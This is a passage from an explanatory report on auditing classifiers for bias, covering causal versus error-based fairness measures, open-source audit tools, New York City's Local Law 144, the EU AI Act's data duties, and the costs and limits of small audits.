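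One weakness of the test is that it uses the recorded outcome as the standard along an acceptable path. If police are more likely to catch non-White reoffenders, a classifier that matches the records will reproduce that difference.

A classifier can also fail an audit because of its cut-off. In the loan records, the indirect effect is 6 points for repayment but 8 for the attribute-blind lender's approvals, and the spurious effect rises from 2 points to 8. The lender would fail on both paths even if the law allowed it to consider jobs and age, because turning scores into approvals enlarges the differences.

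Finally, the test is easy to pass with too little data. Plečko and Bareinboim accept the spurious path because the two effects don't differ significantly, but with too few records even a large difference may not be significant. An auditor can instead set a tolerance in advance, such as 2 points, and require the whole interval for the difference to lie within it.

### What current tools compute

No single tool covers the whole procedure. Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 are established open-source libraries for comparing groups, while faircause applies Plečko and Bareinboim's causal methods. Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* (2025) presents a causal library from Amazon.

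| Tool | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Error rates and rates of positive predictions for each group, with the gaps between them, overall or within subgroups that the auditor defines |
| AI Fairness 360 | Similar group measures, along with methods for reducing gaps and a search for subgroups where predictions and outcomes differ most |
| faircause | The direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap, under the standard fairness model |
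| CausalFairnessInAction | The same three parts, a partial split of error gaps, and whether an individual's prediction would change with the attribute |

All four tools leave the choice of label to the auditor, and the causal tools also depend on the causal diagram the auditor draws. Amazon's library doesn't include statistical tests, so the auditor has to add confidence intervals.

For a classifier trained on the Adult data, Mahajan reports that women were 20.3 percentage points less likely than men to receive a high-income prediction, and that 16.5 points of this difference were a direct effect. But the library couldn't explain the gap in error rates, because it leaves out mediators when it splits those rates, and the classifier retrained without mediators predicted a low income for everyone.

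For COMPAS, retraining without the mediators widened the racial gap in false positives from 25 to 41 points. The library's estimate of the direct effect was about 30 of those 41 points, and it applies to the retrained classifier, not the original.

For law school grades, the library estimates a gap of 0.98 between the average predictions for White and Black students, all of it from direct or indirect effects of race. Yet it estimates that changing a student's race would change the prediction by only 0.001. Mahajan takes this as a sign that fairness can differ between groups and individuals. But the causal diagram has no confounders, so the average individual change should equal the group gap. At least one of the figures must be wrong or measure something else.

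### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 and the EU's AI Act both require checks for bias, but neither requires auditors to compare errors with causal effects. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use an automated tool for employment decisions only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city's rules require an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two:

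impact ratio = category's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any category.

This measures the raw gap in predictions. It doesn't depend on who was qualified, so it can't reveal errors. It also doesn't cover age, and the law sets no minimum ratio.

An overall ratio can also hide opposite gaps in different jobs. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black applicants apply for each of two jobs. A tool selects 50% of White and 30% of Black applicants for one job, and 20% of White and 40% of Black applicants for the other. Overall, it selects 35% of each race, a perfect ratio of 1. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

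Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025. Among 32 companies, the city had found one problem and the comptroller at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Companies also largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicted more aggressive enforcement by the department in general.

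Article 10 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 10*, consolidated text from July 2026) requires providers of high-risk systems to state what their data are supposed to measure, examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and identify gaps. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. These duties correspond to checking the label and the sample, but the article doesn't specify a measure of error or effect.

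The duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those for employment and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. For high-risk systems in products that already fall under EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028.

### Costs and the risk of excuses

Auditors need to know people's race or sex to compare groups, but companies often don't have this information or aren't allowed to use it freely. The EU's 2026 regulation lets companies process special categories of data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be enough. They must protect the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The ban on sharing could make it hard for outside auditors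 to examine the data. Sex and age are not special categories, so these conditions don't cover them.

Auditors sometimes infer race from names and addresses instead. If the groups are equally large and a share e of each is in the wrong category, regardless of outcome, then

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap.

With 10% of people in the wrong category, a 10-point gap would appear to be 8 points.

Estimating a causal effect in a subgroup also takes many more records than estimating an error level. About 385 people are enough to estimate an error level near 50% to within 5 points. An auditor needs about 390 people with each value of the sensitive attribute to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect on an outcome near 50%, and about 9,800 with each value to have the same chance of detecting a 2-point effect. Choosing subgroups in one half of the records and testing them in the other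 doubles these numbers.

Causal measures also require expertise. Mahajan says that practitioners rarely use them because they are hard to compute and people disagree about the causal diagram. To determine whether race influences the type of loan people apply for, an auditor needs statistical skill as well as help from people who know the lending business and applicants who have been through the process.

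A more serious objection is that the audited company can use causal assumptions to explain a disparity away. The attribute-blind lender could say that its entire 16-point approval gap results from age and jobs, and report a direct effect of zero. Each extra variable the company insists on holding fixed could serve as another excuse. The company can also relabel an indirect effect as spurious by omitting an arrow from race to some input.

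A company can make excuses with error analysis too, by choosing a convenient label, measure or set of subgroups. But a raw gap is harder to dispute than an adjusted one, so the auditor should publish the raw gap first. Someone other than the company should then choose the causal diagram and the acceptable causal paths before seeing the results. If the company proposes a further explanation, it should provide the data to test it, and the audit should show the gap with and without the adjustment. These rules let readers see how much of the conclusion depends on the assumptions, which may still be false.

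### What a small audit can still do

With a few hundred records, an auditor can't rank many subgroups by effect, but can still check whether the label measures the right thing, because that relies more on documents and interviews than on data. The auditor can also choose one or two subgroups in advance, based on complaints or knowledge of the field, and compare recorded outcomes and rates of the more harmful kind of error between the groups.

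If the auditor can run the classifier, they can easily test the effect of changing the sensitive attribute in the input, without needing known outcomes. If they do this for 300 randomly chosen applicants and no decision changes, they can be 95% confident that the change would alter the decision for fewer than about 1% of all such applicants. The auditor should also try changing likely proxies, such as a postcode or a gap in employment, as long as the edited applications remain realistic.

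Auditors with small samples should also report the smallest effect they had a good chance of detecting. With 100 women and 100 men in a subgroup and outcomes near 50–50, that effect is about 20 percentage points. If an audit of this size finds no significant difference, the company can't reasonably claim that the attribute has no effect.
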